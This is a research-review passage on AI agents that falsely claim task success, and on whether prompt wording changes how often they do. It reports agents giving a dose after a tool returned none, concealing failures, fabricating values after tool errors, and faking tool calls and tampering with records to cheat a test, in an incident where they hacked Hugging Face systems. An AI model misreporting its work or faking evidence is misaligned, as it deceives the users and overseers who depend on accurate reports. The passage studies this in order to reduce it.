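The experiment by Kaddour and colleagues gives mixed support to the idea that agents treat their own output as evidence of success. In one case, a model that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk. Another copy, which had also seen a plausible patch, estimated 82%, but the patch failed. When the models judged unfinished attempts, however, their confidence usually fell as the work went on. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. These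 estimates should have risen if reading more of its own work always made an agent more confident.

Confidence fell almost as much on attempts that succeeded as on those that failed, so the drop was not a sign of good judgement either. The models seem to have responded to how the work looked. An unfinished attempt looks less convincing than a finished patch, whether or not the code works.

### Mistakes, habits and deception

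A false report can come from a mistaken inference, as when the trader sincerely expects a profit. It can also come from a habit that training rewarded, which the agent follows without considering whether the report is true. Deliberate deception requires the agent to have the information that its report is false and to make the report so that somebody will believe it.

Guo and colleagues call the behaviour they measured deception, but their definition requires only that a report look more successful than the work behind it. They also say that agents could behave this way without intending to deceive, because training rewards answers that look complete and error messages are easy to treat as minor. Smyth and colleagues compare reports only with the agent's record and infer nothing about intent.

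Auto-suggestive delusion is a poor explanation for many of these reports, because the agents had the information they needed to report the failure. In the file-review experiment, they had a record of every file they had opened. In some of the cases described by Guo and colleagues, the agent's own program had printed "Dose found: None" before the agent gave the user a specific dose. The agent didn't lack the information, but it may have ignored the message out of habit.

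*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) describes a similar uncertainty about agents acting in simulated physical environments. Some reported success before making any progress. They may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to end the task, and the experiment could not distinguish between the two. Others reached the goal but failed to report it. One model did this in 201 of its 399 successful attempts, which looks more like unreliable reporting than a wish to appear successful.

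The evidence of deliberate deception is stronger when an agent works to make a false report convincing. Smyth and colleagues recount a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their records and tested ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A mistaken belief that they had succeeded would not explain why agents faked evidence.

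Researchers could separate the explanations by showing the same model the record in a new conversation and asking whether the task is finished, much as Zhang and colleagues asked models about their earlier claims. If the model still thinks the task is finished, it probably made a mistake. If it recognises the failure, it could have reported the failure the first time, though the test would not show why it didn't.

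### Whether the prompt changes false reports

None of these studies isolates the effect of a success description. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, where they made Gemini 2.5 Flash call a tool that never returned a usable value. They counted a reply as dishonest if it asserted a value anyway or invented a reason for withholding one. The main comparison used 688 questions.

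| Instructions to the model | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| Answer the question | 10.2% |
| Base the answer on the value the tool returns | 14.1% |
| The same, but first state whether retrieval succeeded or failed | 0.9% |

The instruction in the second row is worded as if the tool will return a value, but it doesn't describe the model as an expert or the answer as correct. The rate was 24.7% with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a popular framework for building agents, though Sethi and colleagues used a different procedure to measure it.

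The tool's own message mattered more than these instructions. Under the second prompt, the model never replied dishonestly when the tool returned "status: error". When the tool returned "status: ok" without a usable value, 18.8% of the model's replies were dishonest on average, rising to 45.3% when the tool had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]". The word "ok" falsely described the result as a success, and the model may have relied on it. But the tool outputs marked "ok" also differed in content from those marked "error", so a cleaner test would attach each status to the same empty output.

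Prompts that leave no room to report failure seem to make false reports more common. Guo and colleagues found that removing the demand for a particular answer format lowered the rate at which three models concealed failures by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. Telling the models not to guess and to report problems also helped, but they still concealed 25% to 50% of failures. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) reports false success in 85% of cases where the prompt forced a choice between set answers, and in almost none where the prompt mentioned an expected answer. But the tasks also differed between these kinds of prompt, so the wording may not explain the difference.

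In *Empty Commitments*, models made fewer promises they could not keep when they played a customer-support agent than when they played a general assistant. The support role, which is not an expert persona, may have helped by making the limits of the job clearer.

Overconfidence fell by up to 15 points when Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing models to look for bugs before estimating whether a patch was correct. GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for good and bad patches, so it became more cautious without getting better at telling them apart. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for bad patches, which suggests that looking for bugs gave them useful information, but the experiment was too small to be sure.

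To test success descriptions directly, an experimenter could give agents the same tasks, some of them impossible, and add to each prompt an expert persona, an outcome stipulation, an irrelevant sentence of similar length, or nothing. The experimenter would then use the records to count the tasks agents finished, and the agents' reports to count the tasks they claimed to have finished. A success description might raise both numbers if it helped agents finish more of the possible tasks but also led them to claim more often that they had finished impossible ones.
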